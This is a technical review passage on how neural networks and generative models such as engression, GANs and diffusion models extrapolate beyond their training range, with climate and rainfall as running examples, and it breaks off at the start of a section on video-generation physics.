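Noise makes the ambiguity harder to remove. Suppose two candidate functions differ by a typical amount ε inside the training window (the root mean square of the gap), and there are *n* observations with random errors of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for at least one of the two candidates, any method of choosing between them will be right with a probability of at most

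Φ(√*n* · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If ε is 0.01, σ is 0.2 and there are 100 observations, the limit is Φ(0.25), or about 60%, which is little better than tossing a coin. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back training data, is subject to the same limit, since the held-back data come from the same window.

With 10,000 observations the limit rises to 99%, so more data can separate this pair. But other candidates lie closer together, and some agree exactly inside the window. For those, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% however many observations there are.

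One extra ReLU unit is enough to make two networks that agree inside the training range and differ outside it. Adding *c* · max(0, *x* − 3) to the network that fitted *x*² between −3 and 3 changes nothing inside that range, so the network fits the training data equally well for any value of *c*. At *x* = 6, the new unit adds 3*c* to the prediction. With *c* = 3.5 the network would predict 36, which happens to be correct, and with *c* = −10 it would predict −4.5. The value of *c* after training depends on the starting weights and the training procedure, not on the data.

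Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, give a general version of this result. If part of the test distribution lies outside the training range and a technical condition holds, some two-layer networks agree perfectly with each other on the training distribution but differ greatly on the test distribution. The result concerns what networks can represent, and doesn't show that gradient descent will find the ones that extrapolate badly. Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that training selects fairly simple continuations, though these may still be wrong.

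A few observations from just outside the training window can help far more than many from inside it. Aguilar and colleagues show that if two candidates separate at a rate of at least *r* outside the window, the typical gap between them in a strip of width √3 · ε/*r* beyond the edge is at least as large as it is inside the window. With ε = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, the strip is only 0.17 wide. For a warming climate, such observations become available only as the warming happens, unless a physics-based simulation supplies them in advance.

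The ambiguity is serious for quantities that grow with temperature, as rain does in the earlier storm example. Aguilar and colleagues also compared *x*² with 4^(*x*−1). The two functions are equal at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 and stay close in between, but at *x* = 10 *x*² is 100 and the exponential is 262,144. An ordinary network trained on noisy values between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 had an error between 2 and 10 of 85% when the data came from *x*² and 100% when they came from the exponential.

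### Assumptions that settle the continuation

The argument so far places almost no restrictions on the true function. With some restrictions, guarantees become possible, and Dong and Ma prove one for additive functions, in which each variable contributes separately.

Suppose a model of this kind has learned values of 2 for cold, dry days, 5 for cold, wet days and 4 for warm, dry days. Moisture adds 3, so the value for warm, wet days must be 4 + 3 = 7, even if the data included no such days. If the training data had contained only cold, wet days and warm, dry days, the model could not have separated the effects of temperature and moisture. Dong and Ma's condition for variables with a few possible values rules out data that split into separate blocks like this.

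They have in mind cases such as predicting lightning on the east coast of the United States with a model trained on the west coast, where rain and low temperatures tend to come together. Each variable covers a similar range on both coasts, and only the combinations are new. Their guarantee requires the ranges to overlap in this way, so it doesn't cover temperatures higher than any in the training data.

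In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) obtain guarantees for values beyond the training range by assuming that the target function is holomorphic, a strong form of smoothness. The exact values of a holomorphic function on a small interval determine it everywhere it extends, but small errors in those values can lead to enormous errors farther away. For functions of one variable, extrapolation is unstable without a further constraint, such as a limit on the function's size.

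Adcock and colleagues show that functions of very many variables can be easier to extrapolate, provided the later variables have less and less influence. The error then falls as the number of training examples *m* increases, even if every test point lies outside the training range. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like *m*^(1 − 1/*p*), where a smaller *p* requires the influence of the later variables to fade faster. With *p* = ½, doubling the data halves the error. The conditions also limit how far outside the training range one can extrapolate.

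The theorems apply to polynomials and to specially designed tanh networks that imitate polynomials. Adcock and colleagues also tested more standard networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on a simulation of fluid flow. The error outside the training range also fell in these tests, though more slowly than the error inside it.

More data from inside the range can therefore sometimes improve extrapolation. These results are compatible with the indistinguishability argument, because the smoothness assumption rules out functions that agree inside the range but diverge abruptly outside it. A modeller still has to know that the assumption holds. It seems plausible for many problems in physics and engineering, but less so for daily rain, which is zero on many days and very heavy on a few.

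### A test in which the true function is known

Nobody knows in advance how real climate data will continue, so Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025) emulated a formula instead in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*. The formula calculates how much carbon dioxide plants take up through photosynthesis. It multiplies factors including sunlight, carbon dioxide concentration, leaf cover, temperature, dryness of the air and soil moisture, then adds random noise. Some factors, such as the one for temperature, stop changing in extreme conditions, while those for sunlight and carbon dioxide keep changing.

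The inputs came from simulations of the past and future climate, and the training data covered 1850 to the present. Reimers and colleagues added wind speed, which has no effect in the formula, as a distraction. Each of the four then built a model without knowing which input was which. They built a linear model, a feedforward network, an attention-based model and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series step by step and keeps a running memory.

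A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than always predicting the mean. All four models scored above 0.9 in cross-validation and above 0.7 at sites on other continents. In the changed climate, three of them scored below 0.6, which means almost no skill. Good scores on the two easier tests therefore didn't show that a model would work in a changed climate.

Judging by their slopes, most models responded to their inputs about as strongly as the true formula does without the conditions under which some factors level off. They had apparently learned the rising part of the relation but not where it levels off, so they would have kept extending a trend that should have stopped. The LSTM did best, and Reimers and colleagues point out that its design limits how large its output can be.

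That explanation fits the results, but the test can't rule out other causes. The simulated plants can carry effects over from one year to the next, so the LSTM's memory may have helped as well. And with only one model of each type, each built by a different person, some of the difference could come from the builders' skill or from luck.

### When networks extend a line and when they revert

Good evidence supports both reversion and straight-line extension, and a result by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos helps explain how both can occur. He showed that when a model learns by gradient descent, its prediction for a new input equals its output before training plus a correction from each training example. Each correction depends on the model's errors on that example during training and on how similar the example is to the new input. Two inputs are similar in this sense if changing the weights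 to alter the output for one also alters the output for the other.

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) concludes from this that all networks trained on labelled examples are, in a way, only interpolating. The original result assumes infinitely small training steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends it to common training methods, but its assumptions exclude ReLU.

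Outside the training range, a network's predictions depend largely on how an input's similarities to the training inputs change as it moves away. Ziomek and colleagues' results for infinitely wide networks rest on this. In a ReLU network without normalisation, the similarities eventually grow in proportion to the size of the input, so the predictions follow a straight line. Layer normalisation stops this growth. With a very large number of input variables, the growth starts only far out, and most pairs of training inputs point in nearly unrelated directions, which makes runaway growth unlikely.

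As in the earlier single-layer example, an input that goes further in a familiar direction strengthens the signal, while an unfamiliar kind of input tends to weaken it.

The studies behind the two views mostly tested different situations. Xu and colleagues moved simple numerical inputs away from the origin, while Kang and colleagues gave networks blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual images and texts. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about divergence to regression networks without normalisation and without a limit on their output, such as the maximum of 1 for a classifier's probabilities. But limited outputs don't fully explain reversion, because Kang and colleagues also saw it in networks that predicted rewards or ages, which had no such limit.

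The next table applies this to the storm example, where average rainfall doubles with every 10 °C and the training data stop at 20 °C. At 40 °C the true average would be 80 mm.

| Situation | Likely behaviour | Prediction at 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, ReLU, no normalisation, and a familiar variable goes beyond its range | Straight line | About 48 mm |
| The same, but with layer normalisation or a saturating activation | Plateau | A fixed level that depends on the fitted weights |
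| Many inputs, and the new case is unfamiliar in kind | Close to the optimal constant solution | About 11 mm |

These are tendencies, and a large number of inputs doesn't guarantee that predictions on unfamiliar data will move towards the average. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from photographs of faces, leaving out one of the dataset's five ethnic categories. On the missing category, the best networks with layer normalisation explained almost half of the variation in age, and networks without it did clearly worse. If unfamiliar faces had simply pushed every prediction towards the average, normalisation should have made little difference.

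In some cases neither prediction applies. A new combination of familiar values may be easy or hard to predict, depending on whether the variables affect the output separately. Polynomial networks can curve beyond the training range, and a pretrained model such as TimesFM can continue a pattern it learned from other data.

It is hard to predict whether climate emulators will extend their last trend. They often take in thousands of values and include normalisation layers, which favours a plateau or an average. But warming raises many temperatures together, much as a hot day in the training data does, and such a change could strengthen the signal. The theorems describe idealised networks at the extremes, and they don't give the size of either effect in an emulator of ordinary width facing a few degrees of warming.

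## The view that learning the whole distribution helps a model extrapolate

Many functions can fit the same training data, and extra information can help to choose between them. A deterministic regressor learns only one summary for each input, such as the average outcome. Shen and Meinshausen argue that the spread of outcomes around the average can show how the function continues beyond the training range. Their method, engression, trains a neural network to draw random outcomes for each input. It probably has the strongest theoretical support of any generative approach to extrapolation, but that support depends on an assumption about where the randomness enters.

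### Noise before the curve or after it

Statisticians usually write a regression as

*Y* = *g*(*X*) + η,

where *g* is a curve and η is random noise that doesn't depend on the input *X*. Shen and Meinshausen call this post-additive noise, because the noise joins after *g* has acted. With pre-additive noise, it joins the input first:

*Y* = *g*(*X* + η).

Their full model also has a linear term, β*X*, which is zero in the following example.

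Suppose *g*(*u*) = e^*u*, the training inputs go up to 2, and the noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1. With pre-additive noise, the median outcome at *x* = 2 is e², or about 7.4. When the noise is close to +1, the outcome is close to e³, or about 20.1, which is the value of *g* at 3, an input outside the training range. The spread of outcomes at the edge of the range therefore shows how the curve behaves beyond it.

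With post-additive noise, the outcomes at *x* = 2 lie between 6.4 and 8.4. Their spread shows the size of the noise but gives no information about *g*(3). *Progression* (2024), which proposes a different extrapolation method, also notes that under post-additive noise, the outcomes at an input contain information about the curve only at that input.

To use the pre-additive spread, a model has to work out how much noise is behind each outcome, and it can do this inside the training range. At *x* = 1, three quarters of the outcomes are below 4.5. The median outcome reaches 4.5 at *x* = 1.5, so three quarters of the noise values must be below 0.5. At *x* = 2, three quarters of the outcomes are below 12.2, so *g*(2.5) must be 12.2. Repeating this for other quantiles traces the curve up to *g*(3).

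Taking logarithms turns the example into ln *Y* = *X* + η, a straight line with constant noise, which is easy to extrapolate. Researchers often choose a transformation like this by hand, but engression in effect learns one from the data.

### The energy loss

An engression network *G*(*x*, ε) receives the input *x* and random numbers ε. Training minimises the energy loss,

E[ |*Y* − *G*(*X*, ε)| − ½ |*G*(*X*, ε) − *G*(*X*, ε′)| ],

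where ε and ε′ are independent draws. For a single outcome variable, this is the CRPS averaged over the training data.

As in the CRPS, the first term penalises samples far from the outcome and the second rewards spread. If training minimised only the first term, the network would learn to ignore ε and return the conditional median.

At *x* = 2 in the example, a network that always returns the median has a first term of 4.0 and a second term of zero, so its loss is 4.0. A network that draws from the true distribution has a larger first term, 5.4, because its samples often miss the outcome, but the second term subtracts 2.7 for their spread, so its loss is 2.7. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the samples follow the true distribution throughout the training range.

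### How much the training data leave open

Shen and Meinshausen measure the ambiguity beyond the training range with a quantity they call extrapolation uncertainty. For a given class of functions, the extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest gap that can appear, up to δ beyond the edge of the range, between two functions in the class that agree everywhere inside the range.

| Class of functions | Extrapolation uncertainty | Reason |
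|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | Two lines that agree over an interval are the same line |
| Slope never steeper than *L* (Lipschitz) | 2*L*δ | One function can climb at slope *L* while the other falls at slope *L* |
| Monotone (never changes direction) | Infinite | One function can stay almost level while the other rises as steeply as it likes |

The same idea works for distributions. The uncertainty is then the largest distance between two conditional distributions that agree throughout the training range.

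Their first theorem assumes, for both noise models, that the noise is unbounded and that every candidate *g* is strictly monotone and twice differentiable. Under these assumptions, the extrapolation uncertainty is zero at any distance from the data with pre-additive noise, but infinite with post-additive noise. A post-additive model can extrapolate only if *g* comes from a class, such as the linear functions, in which a function's values inside the training range determine its values outside it.

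Infinitely many functions fit the same data, as argued earlier, but the pre-additive assumption rules out all but one of them. The result also depends heavily on the noise being unlimited, so that outcomes of every possible size occur at every input, if only very rarely. As *Progression* points out, the outcomes at a single input are then enough to identify *g* on its whole domain. Identifying *g* this way requires knowing the distribution of the noise, which a model has to learn by comparing different inputs. It also requires infinitely many observations, since any real dataset has a largest outcome.

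### How far past the boundary the guarantee reaches

Shen and Meinshausen therefore prove a second result, for symmetric noise that never exceeds a maximum size η_max. They assume that the training inputs cover everything up to a boundary *x*_max, that *g* is strictly monotone, twice differentiable and not linear, and that the data really follow the pre-additive model. Engression then recovers *g* exactly up to

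*x*_max + η_max.

In the example, this is 2 + 1 = 3. Noisier data extend the reach, so the noise becomes an advantage.

The α-quantile of the outcomes at *x* is *g*(*x* + *Q*_α), where *Q*_α is the α-quantile of the noise. Engression recovers this quantile only up to *x* = *x*_max + η_max − *Q*_α, so recovering *g* up to 3 doesn't make every prediction correct up to *x* = 3. The table applies the formula for this limit to the example.

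| Quantile of the outcomes | Noise at that quantile | Correct up to *x* = |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% (median) | 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 2.02 |

The guarantee for the highest quantiles, which matter most in forecasts of extreme rain or heat, barely extends past the boundary. At each limit in the table, the quantile has just reached 20.1, the largest outcome in training. Unless the linear term adds to it, the guarantee covers new inputs but not outcomes larger than any in training.

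The average depends on all the quantiles, including the highest, so the theorem doesn't fully determine it anywhere beyond *x* = 2. If the slope of *g* also can't exceed *L*, the remaining uncertainty about the average at *x* = 2.5 is *L*/16 for engression and *L*/2 for squared-error regression. At *x* = 12, it is 9*L* for engression and 10*L* for regression. Engression's advantage never exceeds *L* · η_max, which is small compared with the total uncertainty far from the data.

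These results also assume unlimited data. If the inputs in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 2, only about one training case in 800 gives information about the last stretch of the curve, between 2.9 and 3. For a quadratic curve, Shen and Meinshausen prove an error bound that shrinks with the cube root of the number of training cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

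### Why a generative model alone is not enough

The method needs both pre-additive noise and a model that learns the whole distribution. If the noise is post-additive, even a perfect model of the distribution inside the training range gives no information about the curve outside it.

If the noise is pre-additive, a model that learns only the average or the median discards the part of the data that is useful for extrapolation. Any monotone curve that matches the right values inside the training range is still a valid solution, and these curves can differ by any amount outside it.

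Fitting a separate curve to each quantile doesn't help either, because each curve could continue in its own way beyond the training range, even though together they describe the whole distribution. In the pre-additive model, a single function *g* has to produce all the quantiles, so an upper quartile of 12.2 at *x* = 2 forces the median at *x* = 2.5 to be 12.2. This link between quantiles lets the model extrapolate, and a generative model without it has no guarantee of doing so.

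### Tests on simulated and real data

In simulations where the assumption held, engression performed much as the theory predicts. Shen and Meinshausen generated data from four curves with pre-additive noise, using inputs up to 2 and noise mostly between −2 and 2, and trained each method 20 times. Up to about *x* = 4, the theoretical limit, engression's median predictions hardly varied between runs. The predictions of networks trained on squared or absolute error varied widely as soon as inputs left the training range. Each simulation had at least 50,000 training examples, far more than are available for many real problems.

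In their first test on real data, Shen and Meinshausen predicted the concentration of nitrogen oxides in polluted air from the hydrocarbon concentration. They trained on the quarter of the data with the lowest hydrocarbon readings. They used the same network designs, with 3 to 9 layers, for engression and squared-error regression, and trained each design ten times from different random starting weights.

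Both methods fitted the training data about equally well. Above the training range, engression's predictions stayed close to the measurements for some distance and then drifted away moderately. The squared-error networks' predictions varied widely from run to run, and varied more as layers were added. This clearly shows that engression can be more stable, but the comparison covers only one pair of pollutants.

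A larger study used 59 prediction tasks from six datasets, including climate simulations, a health survey, gene activity, birth weights and air pollution. Each task had a single input. The researchers cut the data at five different points and trained on either the lower or the upper part, which gave 590 tests. For each test, they trained three types of neural network with 18 settings each, making 31,860 models in total. They chose the networks' settings by cross-validation on the training data. The table shows how often each method's squared error outside the training range was well above that of the best method in the same test.

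| Method | More than 10% above the best | More than 30% above | More than double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Network trained on absolute error | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Network trained on squared error | 56% | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest (tree-based) | 83% | 62% | 28% |

Engression did best by every measure and rarely failed badly. But the network trained on absolute error did much better than the one trained on squared error, though both give a single answer. Some of engression's lead over squared-error networks may therefore come from a loss that is less sensitive to outliers, rather than from learning the distribution.

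The results averaged over all 18 settings favor engression more strongly. Its error was more than 30% above the best in 14% of tests, compared with 64% for the absolute-error networks and 60% for the squared-error ones. Engression depends much less on the choice of settings, which matters because a modeller can't tune a network on data from outside the training range.

### Whether the noise really enters first

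With pre-additive noise, outcomes inside the training range should spread more widely where the curve is steeper. In the exponential example, outcomes lie between 0.4 and 2.7 at *x* = 0 and between 2.7 and 20.1 at *x* = 2. If the data follow a curve but have the same spread everywhere, the noise can't be purely pre-additive.

Real data may contain both kinds of noise. Shen and Meinshausen prove that extrapolation is possible even then for quadratic curves. Post-additive noise adds the same variance at every input, while the variance from pre-additive noise changes with the curve's slope, so a model can separate the two.

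Data that pass this check could still come from a different process. Since e^(*X* + η) equals e^*X* · e^η, the outcomes in the example could also be a typical value, e^*X*, multiplied by a random factor. The typical value could then continue in a straight line after *x* = 2, which would make the median at *x* = 3 14.8 instead of 20.1, even though both processes produce identical training data. So although the check can rule out the pre-additive assumption, passing it doesn't confirm that the assumption holds outside the training range.

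For rainfall, the assumption would mean that an unusually wet storm at 20 °C resembles an ordinary storm at a higher temperature. This might be reasonable if the storm was wet because the air held more moisture than usual. But a storm can also be wet because it moves slowly, and such a storm shows little about ordinary storms in a warmer climate. Dry days are another difficulty, because rainfall stays at zero over a range of conditions and so isn't strictly monotone.

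Shen and Meinshausen also studied a case where the assumption is wrong, using a quadratic curve with post-additive noise and only two input values in training. Suppose the true relation is *x* + *x*² plus noise, and the inputs are 1 and 2. With enough data, engression fits the straight line through the typical outcomes at those two inputs, 4*x* − 2. At *x* = 5 it predicts 18, while the true value is 30.

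Shen and Meinshausen, who introduced engression, consider its straight-line fallback useful because squared-error regression with a quadratic has no unique solution when the training data contain only two distinct input values. This comparison favors engression, since a third distinct value would remove the ambiguity. Ordinary ReLU networks also continue in a straight line beyond their training range, which is why they miss curves there.

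The fallback could also explain the results on real data. Linear regression often came second in the large study, and Shen and Meinshausen suggest that the real relationships may have been close to linear outside the training range. A method that falls back to a line would do well on such data without using the information in the noise.

The study's design supports this doubt. For almost every pair of variables, the researchers predicted each one from the other, but the pre-additive assumption can't hold exactly in both directions unless the relationship is linear. They interpret the good results as evidence that engression can work even when its assumption is wrong. That may be true, but it also means the results don't show that the mechanism in the theorem caused the success.

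### GANs, diffusion models and engression in practice

The theorems hold for any loss that is lowest only at the true distribution, not just the energy loss, so GAN training is compatible with the theory. Shen and Meinshausen also trained engression as a GAN. On their four simulated curves, this version extrapolated about as well as the standard one, and better on two of them.

An ordinary GAN can combine its input and its random numbers in any way, so two generators can produce the same distribution everywhere inside the training range and different ones outside it. A diffusion model adds noise to the outcome, such as a rain map, rather than to the input, such as large-scale weather, so its samples need not follow a single monotone function of the sum of input and noise.

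The theorems therefore don't cover GANs and diffusion models as researchers usually train them, so any claim that these models extrapolate has to rest on experiments, as the rainfall results for GANs do. Most of the theory also deals with one input and one outcome, while a weather model handles thousands of each. Conversely, *Theoretical Analysis of Engression and Reverse Markov Engression* (2026) notes that existing theories of GANs and of flow matching, a relative of diffusion, don't apply directly to generators trained with the energy loss.

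Even standard engression doesn't fully meet the assumptions of its own theory. The networks typically receive random numbers at their intermediate layers as well as at the first, so they can also represent noise that enters late. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025), which uses engression to simulate data for causal studies, describes its model class as containing the pre-additive models, which is weaker than being limited to them. The simulations show that training can still find the right curve when the data are pre-additive, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

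### Later versions of engression

Many later projects use engression mainly as a simple way to learn distributions. *Generalized Engression Models* (Shen, Guo and Bach, 2026) extends it to outcomes such as categories and rankings, and uses it to predict which of 242 plant species occur together in Arctic vegetation plots. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, lists versions for river runoff and the spread of disease.

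*EnScale* (2025) trained a climate downscaling model with losses from the same family. It trained on simulations up to 2089 and tested several methods on 2090–2099. All of them performed nearly as well as they did within the training period, and they differed little from each other. But the climate of that decade differs only slightly from the training climate, so this test couldn't show whether learning the distribution helps.

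Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *ANGLE*, adapt engression to angles, such as wind directions, where 359° and 1° are close together. They prove that if *g* is real analytic, their models can extrapolate a certain distance beyond the training range, whether the noise is pre-additive or post-additive. Real analyticity is a smoothness condition much like the holomorphic one that Adcock and colleagues use, and it makes extrapolation possible without relying on the noise.

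They also applied the method to average wind directions in Indian districts, training it on 517 districts in the south and west and testing it on 220 in the north and east. Its CRPS was 37.8°, compared with 57.8° for the best competing method, even though the winds violated the theorem's assumption of monotonicity.

Much of this gain seems to come from describing uncertainty better. When each method gave a single direction, the average error was 55.9° for the new method and 59.2° for a circular form of linear regression. Random guessing would give about 90°. But the linear method came within 30° of the true direction more often, in 36% of districts compared with 31% for the new method.

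Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, apply pre-additive noise to new combinations of familiar inputs. Suppose that researchers have tested two drugs separately and want to predict their joint effect. In the simplest version of the model, the outcome is

*Y* = *g*(β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + η),

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the doses. If each drug alone can raise the weighted sum of doses to 1, together they can raise it to 2. Noise of up to 1 also pushes the total to 2 in some of the single-drug experiments, so their outcomes show how *g* behaves there. The full method, called DExtrI, adds a separate curve for each input and can include several such interaction terms.

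The next table gives mean squared errors on some of the real datasets, with outcomes scaled by their spread in the training data. For the three engineering datasets, the training set was the 10% of cases in which at most one input was far from its usual value.

| Test data | Squared-error network | Engression | DExtrI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug combinations, O'Neil data | 2.52 | 1.48 | 1.05 |
| Drug combinations, ALMANAC data | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
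| Power plant output | 21.3 | 13.7 | 5.05 |
| Aircraft wing noise | 4.54 | 12.9 | 2.99 |
| Gas turbine output | 7.48 | 36.0 | 1.28 |

Ordinary engression did better than the squared-error network on the first drug dataset and the power plant data, but much worse on the wing noise and gas turbine data, so learning the whole distribution didn't reliably help with new combinations. DExtrI, trained with the same energy loss, did better than engression on all five datasets, probably because its structure separates the effect of each input from the interactions between inputs. Šola and colleagues acknowledge that neither their networks nor the original engression networks enforce all the assumptions in the theory.

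## The view that generative models fail outside their training range too

The engression theorems don't cover ordinary GANs and diffusion models, so the evidence for these models comes from experiments. The clearest experiments use simple drawings and simulated motion, because researchers can set the training range exactly and measure every output. In most of these tests, generative models lose accuracy a short distance outside that range.

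### Drawing outside the trained range

Sethi and colleagues built the Visual Generative Lab, a set of drawing tests that includes the circle test described earlier. For each property, such as the size of a circle or the direction of an arrow, they trained diffusion models from scratch on 10,000 small drawings. Each model is a transformer with about 22 million weights that receives the requested value as a number. A program then measures the drawing and accepts a circle if its radius is within about 5% of the request, or an arrow if its angle is within 5°.

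The table shows how often the drawings were correct. The ± figures are standard deviations across networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. There were ten networks for arrows and three for each of the other properties. The last column gives the score of a simple rule that always draws the nearest training value.

| Property | Training range | Values tested outside it | Correct on new values inside | Correct outside | Nearest-value rule outside |
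|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 1–4 and 21–30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5 ± 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Circle position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre in each direction | At least 4 pixels further out | 97.4% | 29.7 ± 16.8% | 0% |
| Arrow direction | 45° to 315° | The remaining angles | 100% | 68.0 ± 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | No such values | 52.5 ± 34.5% | 0% |

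The rows aren't directly comparable because some tests go further outside the training range than others. All the positions tested were within a sixth of the range's width from its edge, and the size networks made no mistakes at that relative distance.

At every radius outside the training range except 1 pixel, the circles were closer to the requested size than the nearest training radius would have been, so the networks weren't simply copying the edge of the range. They didn't revert to the average training radius either. Very large circles had squarish sides, and circles requested far from the centre usually landed just outside the trained area, sometimes with a stray fragment. Sethi and colleagues cite Choi, Lee and colleagues, who had already reported in 2021 that generative models often do worse on unseen sizes and positions.

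The arrow test shows that the training data do little to determine how a network behaves outside their range. Inside the range, the ten networks were practically identical, with an average error of about 0.3°. Outside it, four stayed accurate at every angle, three had average errors between 8° and 15°, and three broke down near 0°, the angle furthest from the training data. One of those last three drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. A modeller could not have told these groups apart by testing the networks on data from inside the range.

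Arrows are also a fairly easy test of extrapolation. The network receives the angle as a sine and a cosine, which places 359° and 1° close together. The networks therefore had to bridge a gap with training data on both sides, whereas a 30-pixel circle has training data on only one side.

### What widens the usable range

Adding more images of the same training values didn't help. Sethi and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images while keeping the amount of training about the same. On a version of the test that stayed closer to the training range, accuracy went from 77.6% to 80.4% for size and from 81.2% to 64.2% for arrows, but both changes are within the variation between seeds. Training on a larger number of distinct values seemed to help with arrows, since a network trained on angles 30° apart, instead of 1° apart, got only 14.7% right outside its range.

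A network about fourteen times as large had higher average accuracy on position and count, but not on size or arrows. Replacing the transformer with a U-Net, an older convolutional design, raised accuracy on count to 79.6% but lowered it on arrows to 11.2%, no better than the nearest-value rule. Flow matching had lower average accuracy than standard diffusion on all four properties.

The form of the numeric input mattered much more. By default, the first layer multiplies the requested radius by learned weights, so a request for 25 pixels lies further along the same line as a request for 20. Sethi and colleagues also tried two encodings that transformers commonly use to mark word order. These turn a number into a pattern of waves or rotations, and a radius outside the training range produces a pattern the network has never seen. Accuracy on sizes outside the range fell from 51.5% to 7.1% with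 one encoding and 9.9% with the other.

Replacing the number with a sentence, encoded by a text network called CLIP, gave even worse results. In the only run, the model drew all the trained sizes correctly, but only 13.3% of the sizes in between and none outside the range.

An unfamiliar value of one property can also make a model less accurate on another property whose value is familiar. In some models that controlled both position and size, accuracy on familiar sizes fell from 99.7% to 8.9% when the requested position was outside the training range. An unfamiliar size had no such effect on position. If a weather model behaved like this, unprecedented heat could make its winds less accurate even on a day with ordinary winds.

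New combinations of familiar values were much easier. With four shapes and eight colours, models that had seen a quarter of the possible pairs drew 38% of the remaining pairs correctly, and models that had seen three quarters drew all the remaining pairs correctly. The number of images was about the same in both cases, so seeing more pairs helped more than seeing more images of each pair.

### Combining distributions learned separately

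Often, though, the training data contain none of the combinations of interest. Biologists can't test every pair of drugs or gene knockouts, so they want to predict the joint effect from experiments on each one alone. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way of doing this with diffusion models. Its tests use artificial data and room images, not gene experiments.

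Let *P*₀ be the distribution of outcomes without treatment, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ the distributions under each treatment alone. If the two treatments act on separate mechanisms, the distribution under both is

*P*(*x*) ∝ *P*₁(*x*) · *P*₂(*x*) / *P*₀(*x*).

The ratio *P*₁/*P*₀ measures how much more or less likely the first treatment makes each outcome. The formula starts from *P*₀ and applies the ratios for both treatments.

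Diffusion models can use this formula because they learn scores. The score at a point is the gradient of the logarithm of the density, which points towards more probable outcomes. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the score of the combined distribution is *s*₁ + *s*₂ − *s*₀. A diffusion model's noise estimate is the score of the noisy data multiplied by a known negative factor. A popular method therefore combines the three scores in this way at each denoising step.

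This can go wrong for two reasons. First, the sum is exact for clean data but generally not for noisy data, and sampling passes through many levels of noise. Feynman–Kac correction deals with this by running many samples in parallel, weighting each to account for the discrepancy, and repeatedly copying high-weight samples and dropping low-weight ones. Second, the learned scores are inaccurate, especially where there are few training examples.

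Soiffer and colleagues separated the two errors using bell curves, for which they could calculate the exact scores. Suppose an outcome has two coordinates, both with mean 0 and, without treatment, variance 1. One treatment raises the first coordinate's variance to 10, and the other raises the second's to 10. For bell curves, the formula adds the reciprocals of the variances under each treatment and subtracts the reciprocal of the variance without treatment. The first coordinate gets 1/10 + 1 − 1 = 1/10, so its variance under both treatments is 10, as is the second's.

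The combined distribution is therefore wide in both directions, although each treatment widened only one. Both coordinates are more than 3.2 from zero in about one in ten combined outcomes, compared with about one in 2,000 under either treatment alone. The model therefore has to generate many outcomes in a region with almost no training data.

The next table gives the distance between the generated samples and the true combined distribution, so lower is better. The learned scores come from a network trained on 10,000 samples, and the corrected versions run 256 samples in parallel.

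| Training data near the target | Adding scores is exact at all noise levels | Exact scores | Exact scores, corrected | Learned scores | Learned scores, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Yes | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Plentiful | No | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| Thin | Yes | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.82 |
| Thin | No | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 2.83 |

The correction works as intended when the scores are exact, but when they are learned from sparse data, it makes the result three to seven times worse, because the weights are computed from the same faulty scores. In the example above (third row), the correct weights are all equal, so any differences between the computed weights are errors, and the procedure keeps copying the samples whose weights are too high.

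The uncorrected result in that row, 0.39, is less catastrophic than the paper's title suggests, since the target is about three times as wide as those in the first two rows. The correction can also help. On a more complicated target in a thinly covered region, running 16 samples in parallel reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17, although with 256 samples it rose to 2.67.

A test on images of rooms gave similar results. The aim was to generate a room with a couch and one other object, though only about 1.7% of the training images for each source distribution showed both. When the second object was a wall painting, some samples contained both objects, but often only one appeared. When it was a coffee table, which has to share floor space with the couch, the two never appeared together and the images were badly warped. Soiffer and colleagues judged these samples by eye.

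The earlier argument about extrapolation was that many functions fit the same data. In the bell-curve example, the formula removes this ambiguity because the three source distributions determine the combined one. The model still fails because it hasn't learned the sources accurately enough where the formula depends on them, so a correct structural assumption isn't enough by itself.

Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in such settings, no change to the sampling procedure can efficiently fix the problem for models with standard training. They suggest that architectures built to represent separate objects or causes might do better.

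### Balls at untrained speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos in which simple physics determines the correct continuation. (This is a different group from the one behind the reversion hypothesis.) The videos showed coloured balls moving at constant speed, colliding, or falling in an arc. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

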